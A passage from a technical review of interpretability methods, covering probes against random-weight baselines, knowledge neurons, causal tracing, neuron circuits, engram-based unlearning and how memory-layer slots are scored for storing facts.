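so a probe on the output can do exactly as well as a probe on the input, although the layer has learned nothing. ReLU destroys some information, but a feed-forward layer usually has several times as many slots as the stream has numbers, which helps to preserve it.

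*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe on a BERT with random weights predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative more accurately than guessing. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model and counting only the difference between the two results. This can shrink a result considerably. In the benchmark by Ye and colleagues, random weights scored within 0.03 of trained slots at finding known concepts.

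Automatic descriptions have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, and a judge used the descriptions to identify the tokens that activated them. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to nearly chance only when the researchers gave each occurrence of a token a new random starting vector, which removed any sign that the occurrences were the same token.

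Random models mostly gave features tied to one token or a few in every layer, whereas the trained models' features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A probe for a particular word is therefore a poor test of learning. The "return" neuron is better evidence because its response depends on the surrounding code, though only a comparison with random networks could show how much better. Sparse probing also helps because the weights R⁻¹w generally involve every slot, so a random layer that preserves a property is unlikely to concentrate it in one.

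### Readable information that the model may not use

Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by finding the property's direction with a linear probe, removing that direction from the model's activations and seeing whether performance falls. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits this approach to Elazar and colleagues.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studied small models that complete sequences of nested brackets. A probe could estimate how deeply nested a position was (the correlation was about 0.67 in the harder versions of the task), but removing the directions it used didn't reduce accuracy in those versions. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points. These results don't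 show that the models ignore depth, because other interventions suggested that attention uses depth information to find the right bracket. Removing that information in one place may leave another route open.

A probe on a large model can partly identify what the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the direction of a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into autoencoder features. Only about 12% of the probe's most heavily weighted features were also among those that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Removing 16 of these shared features changed 13% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only in the probe and 1% for random ones. When the researchers selected features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features.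 The probe-only features therefore had some effect on the model's answers, and the larger gap depends on the data used to select the features.

### Regenerating the whole input

Reconstruction is a stricter test of a memory vector's contents than a probe for one property. A second network, the decoder, must regenerate the stored input from the vector alone. If it succeeds, the vector must contain every property of the text, including those nobody thought to probe for.

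Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, tested the vector that a model's last layer produces at the last token of a text. This vector is a memory of the current input, not a learned slot. Badger froze each model, trained a decoder on its vectors and counted the tokens the decoder recovered. The test covered transformers and masked mixers, which replace attention with fixed, learned connections between positions. It also covered autoencoders, which here means models trained to reproduce their input text.

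| Training of the frozen model | Text length | Tokens recovered, mixer | Tokens recovered, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 512 | 4.67% | 4.67% |
| Predicting the next token | 512 | 5.48% | 5.01% |
| Reproducing its input, new decoder | 512 | 76.96% | 33.5% |
| Reproducing its input, original decoder | 512 | 91.84% | 43.3% |
| Reproducing its input, original decoder | 256 | 99.6% | 95.4% |

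Ordinary training improved on the result for random weights by less than one percentage point. The two results for random weights are identical, as we would expect if the decoder had always guessed the most common token. Autoencoders kept nearly everything in 256-token texts, so a single vector can hold that much, although the transformer lost more than half of 512-token texts. Existing models with far more training did little better than the small ones. The decoder recovered 35% of tokens from Llama 3.1 1B for 16-token texts and 5% for 512-token texts.

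Badger's explanation is that predicting the next token usually requires only a few of the earlier ones, so training gives a model no reason to pack the whole text into one vector. The model can also still attend to the vectors at earlier positions, so a poor score for the last vector doesn't mean it has lost the information in the text.

Failure is also harder to interpret than success, because a better decoder might have recovered more. In the table, a new decoder recovered 77% from the mixer autoencoder, while the original decoder, which was trained with the autoencoder, recovered 92%. That gap is too small to explain a score of 5%, but it means these figures are lower limits. To apply the same test to a learned slot, researchers would have to regenerate training text from its key and value. The slots that Zhao and Jones rewrite during use come closest to this test, because their training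 step makes them reproduce vectors from the text.

### Whether training changes the content or the readout

Training can also make a model better at producing a text by making existing information easier to read out, without the model storing any more of the text. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate storage from readout for membership signals, the traces that reveal whether a text was in a model's training data. They worked with the residual stream, to which all slots contribute.

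They ran models on mathematics problems followed by reference solutions. At each layer ℓ, they measured how well the stream predicts the solution's next token in two ways:

D(ℓ) = average of (L_null − L_probe)

U(ℓ) = average of (L_null − L_lens)

Each L is the loss on that token. L_null comes from a baseline that uses only token frequencies, L_probe from a trained linear probe, and L_lens from the logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix. D measures what a probe can decode, and U measures what the output matrix can already decode. The gap, G = D − U, is information that a probe can recover but the output matrix can't yet. If L_null is 6, L_probe is 4 and L_lens is 5, then D = 6 − 4 = 2, U = 6 − 5 = 1 and G = 2 − 1 = 1.

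Training may change these scores for all texts, so the researchers subtracted the average change for problems outside the training set (non-members) from the average change for problems in it (members). In Tulu2-7B, tested on two sets of competition problems, ordinary fine-tuning on the solutions raised both D and U more for members, and the differences grew with repeated training. With a reinforcement-learning method that rewards the model for reconstructing solutions, the difference in U reached 0.18 on one set and 0.20 on the other, but there was no comparable difference in D.

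The method made U worse for all problems, by as much as 0.83, so these positive numbers mean only that U worsened less for members. The method also used an earlier guess about which problems were members, and its effect was weaker on a third dataset, where that guess was no better than chance. U is a narrow measure of use, because the logit lens misses whatever later layers do with the information. Each run used only 32 or 64 problems.

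Dai and colleagues also trained probes to classify whole problems as members or non-members. After fine-tuning, the probes did no better than before, even though the token-level scores had changed. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is absent.

In a final experiment, they mixed 64 test problems into the 640 that Qwen2-7B practised on with reinforcement learning, rewarding it mainly for correct final answers and never showing it the reference solutions. Its accuracy on those 64 problems rose from 14.1% to 17.0%, while its accuracy on 64 problems it hadn't practised on fell from 13.2% to 8.8%. Although practice had affected how the model answered, its loss on the reference solutions still couldn't distinguish the two groups (AUROC 0.494), whereas two rounds of ordinary fine-tuning raised the AUROC to 0.908.

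## Which slots produce a given answer

To identify the slots that produce a particular answer, such as "Oslo" after "The capital of Norway is", researchers have to change slots and measure the effect on the answer, or calculate what that effect would be. Probing alone is not enough, because a probe can find a fact in slots that don't contribute when the model states it.

Ablation means switching a slot off. Zero ablation sets the slot's coefficient to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over many texts, which removes only the part of the slot's effect that is specific to this text. Attribution measures how much each slot contributed to the answer. Researchers could measure this by ablating slots one at a time, but a model with 400,000 slots would need 400,000 runs for every prompt, so they usually estimate the contributions from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the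 answer's probability changes as a coefficient changes, and one calculation gives the gradients for every slot.

A slot can be necessary for an answer, sufficient for it, or both. It is necessary if the model stops giving the answer when the slot is disabled, and sufficient if the model still gives the answer when all the other candidate slots are disabled.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched BERT for the feed-forward slots behind single facts. BERT fills in masked words, so a prompt might be "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. If slot i has the coefficient w̄ᵢ on this prompt, its attribution is

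Attr(i) = w̄ᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄ᵢ)/∂wᵢ dα

Here P(αw̄ᵢ) is the probability of "Dublin" when the slot's coefficient is a fraction α of its normal value. The researchers raised α from 0 to 1 in 20 steps and averaged the gradients from each step, a method called integrated gradients. Taking the gradient only at full strength can understate a slot's importance, because when a model is already 98% sure of an answer, a small change to any coefficient barely moves the probability.

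For a single slot, integrating the rate of change from zero to the normal coefficient gives the total change, P(w̄ᵢ) − P(0), which is the drop in probability after a zero ablation of that slot. The gradients save time only if researchers scale all the coefficients in a layer together, because the same 20 steps then give a figure for every slot. These figures add up to the effect of switching off the whole layer.

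A slot can have a high attribution because it responds to the prompt's wording or grammar. Dai, Dong and colleagues therefore wrote each fact in several ways. For each wording, they selected the slots whose attribution was at least a fifth of the highest one, and then kept only those selected for most of the wordings. This left about four "knowledge neurons" per fact in BERT. That number comes from the procedure, because the researchers raised or lowered the required share of wordings for each type of fact until the average fell between two and five.

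Setting the knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct word by 29% on average, and doubling their coefficients raised it by 31%. These percentages are relative, so a probability of 0.50 would fall to about 0.36. Slots chosen only for their large coefficients had little effect. Four slots out of almost 37,000 therefore affect the answer, but most of the support for it came from elsewhere.

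The filter can also wrongly discard a slot that helps recall the fact from only one wording, or wrongly keep a slot that promotes "Dublin" in all sorts of texts, as the "John" neuron promotes "John". The second kind of slot has no information about which country Dublin is the capital of.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place in GPT-2 XL where a fact enters the computation. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle", causal tracing goes as follows:

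1. Run the model normally. Save the residual stream at every layer and token position, and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the starting vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability falls.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but at one layer and one position put the saved vector back. The later layers then compute from the mixture.
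4. Subtract the corrupted probability from the new one. The difference is what that single state recovers.
5. Do the same for every other layer and position.

Over about 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the most effective single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. The researchers then restored only the outputs of one kind of layer, ten layers at a time. At the same token, feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points and attention layers 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

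Restoration is a test of sufficiency, since it shows what one state can do when the subject is otherwise corrupted. It finds a stage of the computation and not a slot. The stream at layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers have added, so restoring it brings back their work too, and ten feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL contain 64,000 slots. (Meng and colleagues also edited facts at this stage, but it is a separate question whether a successful edit confirms the location.)

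Both methods are now dated. Chen, Dejl and Toni point out that most early work studied facts about entities, often with one-token answers, in smaller models. Their attribution method finds groups of relevant neurons in models such as Llama and Mistral, and can handle long answers.

Recent evidence also suggests that a fact has more than one location in a model. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) used a new form of restoration to trace the steps by which a model computes an attribute of a subject. Several steps were necessary, and the path often skipped layers. Models also had more than one path for the same fact, any of which was enough to retrieve it.

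### Two slots for "Paris"

With this kind of redundancy, both ablation and attribution can give misleading results. Suppose two slots each add 3 to the score of "Paris", nothing else adds to it, and the only competing answer has a score of 2.

| Slots switched on | Score of "Paris" | Score of rival | Probability of "Paris" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 2 | 0.98 | Paris |
| Either one | 3 | 2 | 0.73 | Paris |
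| Neither | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | Rival |

Either slot is sufficient to produce the answer, so removing one leaves it unchanged, while removing both changes it. Someone who ablated one slot at a time and looked only at the answer would conclude that neither slot contributes to "Paris". If each slot added 1.5 instead, their total of 3 would beat the rival's 2, but 1.5 alone would lose, so both slots would be necessary and neither would be sufficient.

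How much credit each slot gets depends on the measurement.

| Measurement | Result for each slot |
|---|---|
| Switch off one slot and look at the answer | No effect |
| Switch off one slot and look at the probability | 0.25 |
| Multiply the gradient of the probability by the coefficient, at full strength | 0.05 |
| Integrate the gradients while scaling both slots together | 0.43 |
| Switch off both slots and restore one | 0.61 |

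These values are all correct, but they measure different things. Only the integrated gradients add up to 0.86, the drop in probability when both slots are removed. The plain gradient is tiny because the probability is already close to 1. If we use the score of "Paris" instead of its probability, the plain gradient is exactly 3 for each slot because the score is a simple sum, so gradient attribution on scores finds both slots.

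Ablating one slot at a time can still miss a backup. Suppose slot 2 switches on only when slot 1 is off. The score of "Paris" is then 3 in either case, and ablating slot 1 doesn't change the probability. Slot 2 also gets an attribution of zero, because its coefficient is zero while slot 1 is on. To find the pair, researchers would have to switch off both slots, but a model with 458,752 slots has over 100 billion pairs.

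Real models may contain such backups. The extra paths in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* worked when the researchers activated them. It is unclear whether a model uses these paths in normal operation or they are left over from training.

### How a model looks up an athlete's sport

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how a trained language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. In *Fact Finding*, they reduced the task to five of the model's feed-forward layers. The input to these layers is the sum of a vector for the athlete's first name and one for the surname. The output classifies the sport as baseball, basketball or American football, and it was correct for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

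Even this small task is awkward for a single slot. Let k be the slot's key, and let m, j, t and d be the vectors for Michael, Jordan, Tim and Duncan. Then

k·(m + j) + k·(t + d) = k·(m + d) + k·(t + j)

A slot that responds whenever its dot product is above a threshold can't respond to both the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also responding to at least one of the mixed-up names, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan.

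The simplest way around this would be superposition, with each slot responding to its own set of athletes and the errors cancelling in the sum. The third post in the Google DeepMind series describes three tests of this idea, and it failed all of them:

- If each slot reads the names directly, the five layers shouldn't depend on one another. But replacing one layer's contribution to a later one with its average reduced performance noticeably, especially for the earliest of the five.
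- If a slot recognises an athlete, it should matter equally for everything the model knows about that athlete. The researchers ablated each slot in turn at the name "Jordan" and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects on different facts were almost unrelated. The exception was a moderate correlation between his draft year and the year he played at the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.
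- The slots that pass on the sport should themselves be combining first name and surname. For the median athlete, only about 23% of the combined effect came from them, so earlier slots must have done much of the combining.

The researchers then considered a two-stage scheme in which early layers scramble each pair of names, so that Michael Jordan no longer resembles Michael Smith, and later layers look up the scrambled result. Early layers did break up the additive pattern in the equation. However, a probe could already read some information about the sport from these layers, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly, though with a clear jump at the fourth of the five layers. A partial version of the scheme fits these results, but the researchers admit it is very hard to falsify and that they mostly failed in their larger aim of reverse-engineering the lookup.

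One slot had a recognisable function. Its coefficient separated baseball players from other athletes with an AUROC of 0.89. Mean ablation of this slot raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and zero ablation raised it to 0.559. The probability of the right answer typically fell from about 0.85 to 0.75 with mean ablation and to 0.57 with zero ablation. The choice of ablation therefore makes a large difference, but even zero ablation typically leaves the correct sport ahead.

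This baseball neuron partly amplifies a result that earlier layers have already computed, because its key partly points in the direction of its own value. When the researchers removed that part of the key, along with the other directions that favour baseball, the AUROC fell only to 0.83, so the neuron must do some of the recognition itself. It also responded to text unrelated to baseball, such as "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

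When many slots support an answer, removing one rarely changes which answer the model gives. The researchers therefore recommend measuring loss, which changes even when the answer stays the same.

### Dozens or hundreds of neurons per fact

To find how many neurons must change before a model loses a fact altogether, Shone and Dunlap removed more and more of the neurons involved in recalling it and tracked the probability of the correct answer's first token, which fell gradually. According to a Chinese press report on the work, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), they tested 18 facts, and for 15 of them, losing the fact took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons.

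A total of 273 neurons is far more than the four knowledge neurons per fact that Dai, Dong and colleagues identified, although their study used a smaller model and only weakened the facts. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 273 neurons are still only about 0.06% of the total.

These counts are upper limits, since a different choice of neurons might remove the same fact with fewer changes. Redundancy makes the choice difficult, because researchers who rank neurons in the intact model will underrate any backup that has not yet switched on.

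The neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap consider facts distributed but still readable. According to 凤凰网, when they intervened on the neurons involved in the fact that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model instead named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer. The remaining clues apparently still pointed to Latin American literature. Shone and Dunlap suspect that some hallucinations arise in the same way, when a model lacks a piece of knowledge and gives an answer that fits everything else.

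A neuron can be related to an answer without storing the fact behind it. Suppose a model is asked who wrote a particular book, and one neuron promotes Latin American authors, another promotes novelists and a third promotes names beginning with "G". All three are readable and relevant, but none of them connects the book to its author. That connection comes from the neurons responding together, so a list of what each one means leaves it out.

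### Circuits made of neurons

If a fact or skill depends on a group of neurons, researchers can look for the whole group at once. A circuit is a set of units, with the connections between them, that accounts for a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues rank neurons by attribution, keep the highest, and test the resulting circuit with two scores:

Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness = (m(R) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

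The number m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. It is m(M) for the full model, m(C) when only the circuit works, m(R) when only the rest works, and m(∅) when the researchers have ablated everything. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, since it is sufficient, and a completeness of 0, since nothing outside it can replace it. (The name is confusing, because a lower completeness score is better.)

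In the "Paris" example, m is the lead of "Paris" over its rival. The lead is 4 with both slots, 1 with either slot alone, and −2 with neither. A circuit that contains only slot 1 scores (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5 for faithfulness and 0.5 for completeness, which shows that half of the mechanism is missing. A circuit with both slots scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

Arora and colleagues tested this on grammar. After "The parents", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should give "are" a higher probability than "is". They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, then tested the circuits on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and circuits of the same size made from sparse autoencoder features did no better.

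Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders, but two changes altered that result. Previous studies had mostly treated the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output as its neurons. Using the coefficients as neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The output coordinates have the same weakness as BERT's, because no function acts on them individually.

With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features. The gap closed when the researchers switched to RelP, which computes attributions in a simplified version of the model where the nonlinear parts are held fixed at their values for the current text. In a gated slot, RelP gives each of the coefficient's two factors half the credit, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. It needs one gradient pass, while their version of integrated gradients needed ten. The researchers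 used the simplified model only for the ranking and ran the final tests on the real one.

A good result on grammar may not hold for facts. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) found that autoencoder features influence a model's expression of knowledge more strongly than neurons do. The results may differ because of method, since the choice of coordinates and attribution greatly changed the results for grammar.

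Arora and colleagues traced the factual reasoning a model uses to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They used attribution to pick out 257 neurons, chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. They then multiplied each group's coefficients by a constant to see if the answer changed as expected from the group's label. It did for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling the group for the concept of a state did not change the top answer.

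Rescaling a single neuron from the capital group also changed the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. The neuron controls a step that all the questions share, but it doesn't supply the name of any particular capital.

The interventions are good evidence for the five groups, but the other 234 neurons in the circuit have no identified role. Choosing the 23 neurons for their meaningful descriptions also makes the circuit look tidier than it is. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit is too large for a person to interpret easily.

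### Memory traces that cut across slots

All of these methods take whole neurons or features as their units. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, instead look for the part of each weight matrix that supports a memory. Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory in the brain an engram, and they expect it to meet four criteria. For a network that has learned to recognise cats, these become:

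- **Specificity:** the engram does nothing when the image isn't of a cat.
- **Reactivation:** it reproduces the internal states that the trained network has for cats.
- **Sufficiency:** adding it to an untrained network gives that network the ability to recognise cats.
- **Necessity:** removing it from the trained network takes the ability away and leaves other abilities intact.

To turn the criteria into a calculation, Kwon and colleagues collect a layer's inputs for cats in a matrix X⁺ and its inputs for everything else in X⁻, with one input per column. They assume that the random starting weights contributed very little, so they treat the whole trained matrix W as learned. The engram W⁺ should then make this sum small:

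‖(W⁺ − W)X⁺‖² + ‖W⁺X⁻‖²

The first term is small if the engram does the same with cats as the full matrix, and the second is small if it does nothing with other images. With Σ⁺ = X⁺X⁺ᵀ and Σ⁻ = X⁻X⁻ᵀ, setting the derivative to zero gives

(W⁺ − W)Σ⁺ + W⁺Σ⁻ = 0

and therefore

W⁺ = WΣ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

where † is the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse whenever one exists. The calculation needs no gradients and only one pass through the data.

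If the cat inputs have a total squared size of 9 in one direction and the other inputs have 1, the engram gets 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of the layer's weight in that direction. If the two totals are equal, it gets half. Specificity is therefore only approximate wherever memories overlap, and Kwon and colleagues describe the formula as a soft filter.

In a feed-forward layer, the formula splits every key into a part for the target and a remainder, so any number of slots can belong partly to the engram. This fits the evidence that facts are spread across slots, but it means there is no definite list of the slots that hold a fact.

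Most of the experiments remove engrams. Removing the engram for one class of images lowered an image classifier's accuracy on that class and left its accuracy on other classes largely unchanged. Retraining without the class scores 0.999 on a measure of how well a network forgets that class and keeps the rest. The engram method scored 0.984 after the researchers tuned the strength of the removal, but only 0.930 at the standard strength.

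The language experiments used Llama-3.2-1B and TOFU, a benchmark that tests whether models can forget information about invented authors. With the strength adjusted for each part of the network, removal lowered a score for exact memorisation from 1 to 0.028, while the best of eight iterative methods reached 0.095. Removal took about two minutes, compared with tens of minutes for those methods. But it scored 0.645 on a privacy measure, against 0.955 for the best competitor. A model that never saw the forgotten data would score 1, so the edited model can still be distinguished from such a model.

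These results are weaker evidence of a stored memory than they seem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. After the removal, the layer's weights are WΣ⁻(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†. Whatever W contains, these weights respond weakly to any direction that is common in the target inputs and rare in the others, so removing an engram can stop a layer from responding to certain inputs even if the layer has stored nothing about them. Adding the engram to an untrained network and testing what the network can then do would be a stronger test, because the way the engram is constructed would be less likely to guarantee a pass.

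In Llama-3.2-1B, the engrams were largest, relative to the original weights, in the matrices that attention uses to compare token positions and in the gate matrix of the feed-forward layers. Removing the engrams from only those matrices worked as well overall as removing them everywhere, and forgetting failed when those matrices were left out. An edit to the gate can turn off a slot without changing its value.

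## Slots that the model finds by learned search

A feed-forward layer gets contributions from hundreds or thousands of slots at every token, so researchers have to measure or estimate which ones matter to an answer. A memory layer reads perhaps 128 slots out of a million, and the rest contribute nothing. Software can log those 128 as the model runs, so researchers know which slots could have affected an answer before they switch any off.

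### Two sets of half-keys

Comparing the input with a million keys at every token would be too slow, which is why Lample and colleagues made each key out of two halves. In their largest memory, the layer stores two sets of 1,024 half-keys. Each pair with one half-key from each set addresses its own slot, which gives 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 slots. To read the memory, the layer does the following:

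1. It computes a query vector from its input and cuts the query in half.
2. It takes the dot product of each half with the half-keys in the matching set and keeps the k best from each set.
3. It adds up the scores for all k × k pairs of these and keeps the k best pairs.
4. It applies softmax to the k winning scores and adds up the slots' values, each multiplied by its softmax weight.

With k = 32, the layer needs 2,048 short dot products and 1,024 additions instead of over a million full dot products. The shortcut still finds the k best slots. If a half-key isn't among the k best in its set, k others score higher, and each of them makes a better pair with the same partner, so no pair containing that half-key can be among the k best.

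For example, a memory with two sets of three half-keys has nine slots. Suppose k = 2, and the half-keys score 5, 3 and 1 in one set and 4, 1 and 0 in the other. The two highest-scoring half-keys from each set make four pairs, with totals of 9, 6, 7 and 4. The layer reads the slots with totals of 9 and 7, giving them weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

If those scores had been 2 and 0, the weights would still be 0.88 and 0.12, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The layer reads its k highest-scoring slots even when none of their keys match the text, so a large coefficient doesn't show a match.

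The keys also constrain one another. In the example, 9 + 4 = 6 + 7, and a similar equation holds for every query, as it did for the athletes' names. When training changes one slot's key, it also changes the key of every slot that shares a half with it, 2,046 others in the million-slot memory.

Several heads usually search the memory at the same time. Each head has its own query and half-keys, but all heads share the same values, so with four heads each value has four keys. Lample and colleagues found very little overlap between the slots that two heads chose for the same input, so a slot could easily respond to four unrelated kinds of text. When collecting trigger examples for such a slot, it helps to sort them by head.

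*Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges et al., 2024; ICML 2025) scaled the memory up to 128 billion parameters. With that memory, a model with 1.3 billion other parameters approached Llama 2 7B on factual questions with a tenth of the training computation. The memory helped most on factual tasks, which suggests that the slots store facts but doesn't identify which slot stores which fact.

Berges and colleagues also let three layers share one pool of slots and added a gate:

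output = (y ⊙ Swish(xW₁))W₂

Here y is the weighted sum of values, x is the layer's input, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate can turn a value of (1, 1) into (2, 0) in one text and (0, 2) in another. In the original design, the values went straight into the residual stream and vocabulary projection gave one ranking per value, but with the gate, the ranking depends on the text.

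### An exact record of reads

Unlike a gated feed-forward layer, a memory layer needs no threshold to decide which slots are active. If the model didn't read a slot anywhere in a prompt, deleting the slot's value can't change the answer. The record of slot reads has to cover the whole prompt, because attention can carry the effect of an earlier read to later tokens.

During training, the model's error changes a slot's value only if the model read that slot, so a log of these reads kept throughout training would show which texts could have shaped the slot. This holds exactly for plain gradient descent, but optimisers with momentum or weight decay can also change slots that the model hasn't just read.

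A record of reads also shows which slots the model never reads, and these have nothing to interpret. Lample and colleagues found that the model used only 25.8% of a million slots on their test articles. Normalising the queries during training raised this to 80.3%, which still left about 200,000 slots unread.

In the experiments described next, though, the record for a single training batch listed between about 1,000 and 100,000 different slots. Many of these probably help with general tasks such as grammar, so the model would have read them for almost any text.

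### Scoring the slots for a fact

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, wanted to teach a model new facts without damaging what it already knew. They decided to train only the slots that the model read unusually often for the new text. Their score comes from document search, where a word says more about a document if few other documents contain it. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, write it as

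score(i) = c(i)/C × log((N + 1)/(df(i) + 1))

Here c(i) is the number of times the model reads slot i in the current batch, and C is the total number of reads. N is the number of background batches of ordinary text, and df(i) is the number of those batches in which the model reads slot i at least once.

Suppose a model reads five slots from a small memory at each token, and there are 999 background batches. A slot that the model reads at every token gets 20% of the reads. If that slot also appears in all 999 background batches, its score is 0.20 × log(1000/1000) = 0. Another slot, read at one token in five, gets 4% of the reads. If it appears in only 9 background batches, its score is 0.04 × log(1000/10), or about 0.18.

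Lin and colleagues used a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a memory of about a million slots replaced one feed-forward layer. Four heads read 32 slots each, and the researchers used 1,000 batches of web text as the background. At each training step, they updated only the values of the t highest-scoring slots and froze everything else, including the keys.

They turned 1,000 trivia questions into statements and trained the model on batches of paraphrases, one fact at a time, with t = 500. They then tested it on unrelated questions from another dataset, where its score fell by 11%. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model lowered the score by 89%, and LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the existing ones, lowered it by 71%. All three methods taught the model the new facts about equally well.

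The researchers chose the best optimiser for each method, so the sparse method used a different one from the other two. This difference explains only part of the gap in forgetting, because the sparse method still forgot less when all three used the same optimiser.

### The slots that paraphrases share

Lin and colleagues also looked at how many slots a fact involves. Since training changes only values, it can help with a question only if the model reads some of the trained slots when given that question. They defined a fact's core set as the slots that the model reads for every paraphrase and for the question. A typical core set had 100 to 500 slots. They then found the smallest t with which the model learned to answer, and reported the results for three facts.

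| Fact | Slots in the core set | Slots trained per step to learn it |
|---|---|---|
| The swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin received a four-year ban | 477 | 25 |
| The cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* was called Vienna | 169 | 25 |
| Walter Hagen was the first US-born winner of golf's British Open | 193 | 100 |

They report that t was much smaller than the core set for most questions, but they give both numbers for only these three facts. They also observed that the high-scoring slots tended to be in the core set, and that the model often read them at the edges of names. They based these observations on selected sentences and give no figure for them.

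### From reading to holding

A high score doesn't show that a slot holds the fact. If the fact was new to the model, the slot can't have held it when the researchers first computed the score. The layer chooses slots by comparing queries with keys, and the keys stayed frozen, so the paraphrases about the cat already shared slots before any slot linked *Rising Damp* to "Vienna". The layer must have chosen the shared slots because of something else in the sentences, such as the name of the show or the topic of television.

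The evidence that the slots hold the fact is much stronger after training. Only their values have changed, so those changes must be what lets the model answer. However, the researchers chose which slots to change. When they picked 500 slots by the number of reads alone, without the background correction, the model learned about equally well. The experiment shows which slots can store a fact, but ordinary training might have stored it elsewhere.

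The score also doesn't measure how much a slot contributes. A read adds one to c(i) whether the slot's weight is 0.6 or 0.001, and even a large contribution may be irrelevant to the answer. A slot about doping could be read for every sentence about Smith-de Bruin without affecting whether the model outputs "four".

The background half of the score has better support. If the slots that the model reads for all sorts of text hold things that other abilities need, then training them should cause more forgetting. Choosing slots by reads alone did lead to more forgetting than using the full score, and the difference grew when the researchers trained only 50 slots.

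A direct test of the inference would use facts the model already knows from ordinary training. Researchers could switch off the 25 highest-scoring slots for one fact and check whether the model loses it while keeping other facts about the same person. As a control, they could switch off 25 low-scoring slots that the model reads just as often at the same tokens. Backup slots could still hide an effect, as they do when researchers test whether a slot in a feed-forward layer is necessary, but the record of slot reads would at least show whether the model had started reading different slots.

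### A different score, and a conjecture about shared slots

Goyal and colleagues and a follow-up from the same group, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, tried a score based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

score(i) = p(i) × log(p(i)/b(i))

Here p(i) is the slot's share of reads in the current batch. In the version Gupta and colleagues used, b(i) is its share of all reads in the background, apart from small corrections that avoid division by zero. The earlier score is the same whether the model reads a slot once or a thousand times in a background batch, but this one changes with the number of reads.

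The two scores can rank the same slots in opposite orders. For example, one slot might have 20% of the current reads and 5% of the background reads, while another has 4% of the current reads and 0.01% of the background reads.

| Slot | First score | KL score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of current reads, in all 999 background batches | 0 | 0.28 |
| 4% of current reads, in 9 background batches | 0.18 | 0.24 |

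Both studies added memory layers to Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model trained without them. Goyal and colleagues found that the KL score led to slightly more forgetting when they trained on one set of questions but made learning more stable on another. Gupta and colleagues trained on medical exam questions and measured forgetting in two ways.

| Method | Medical questions | Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | Trivia questions |
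|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Sparse, first score | 34.6% | 12.8 | 25.5% |
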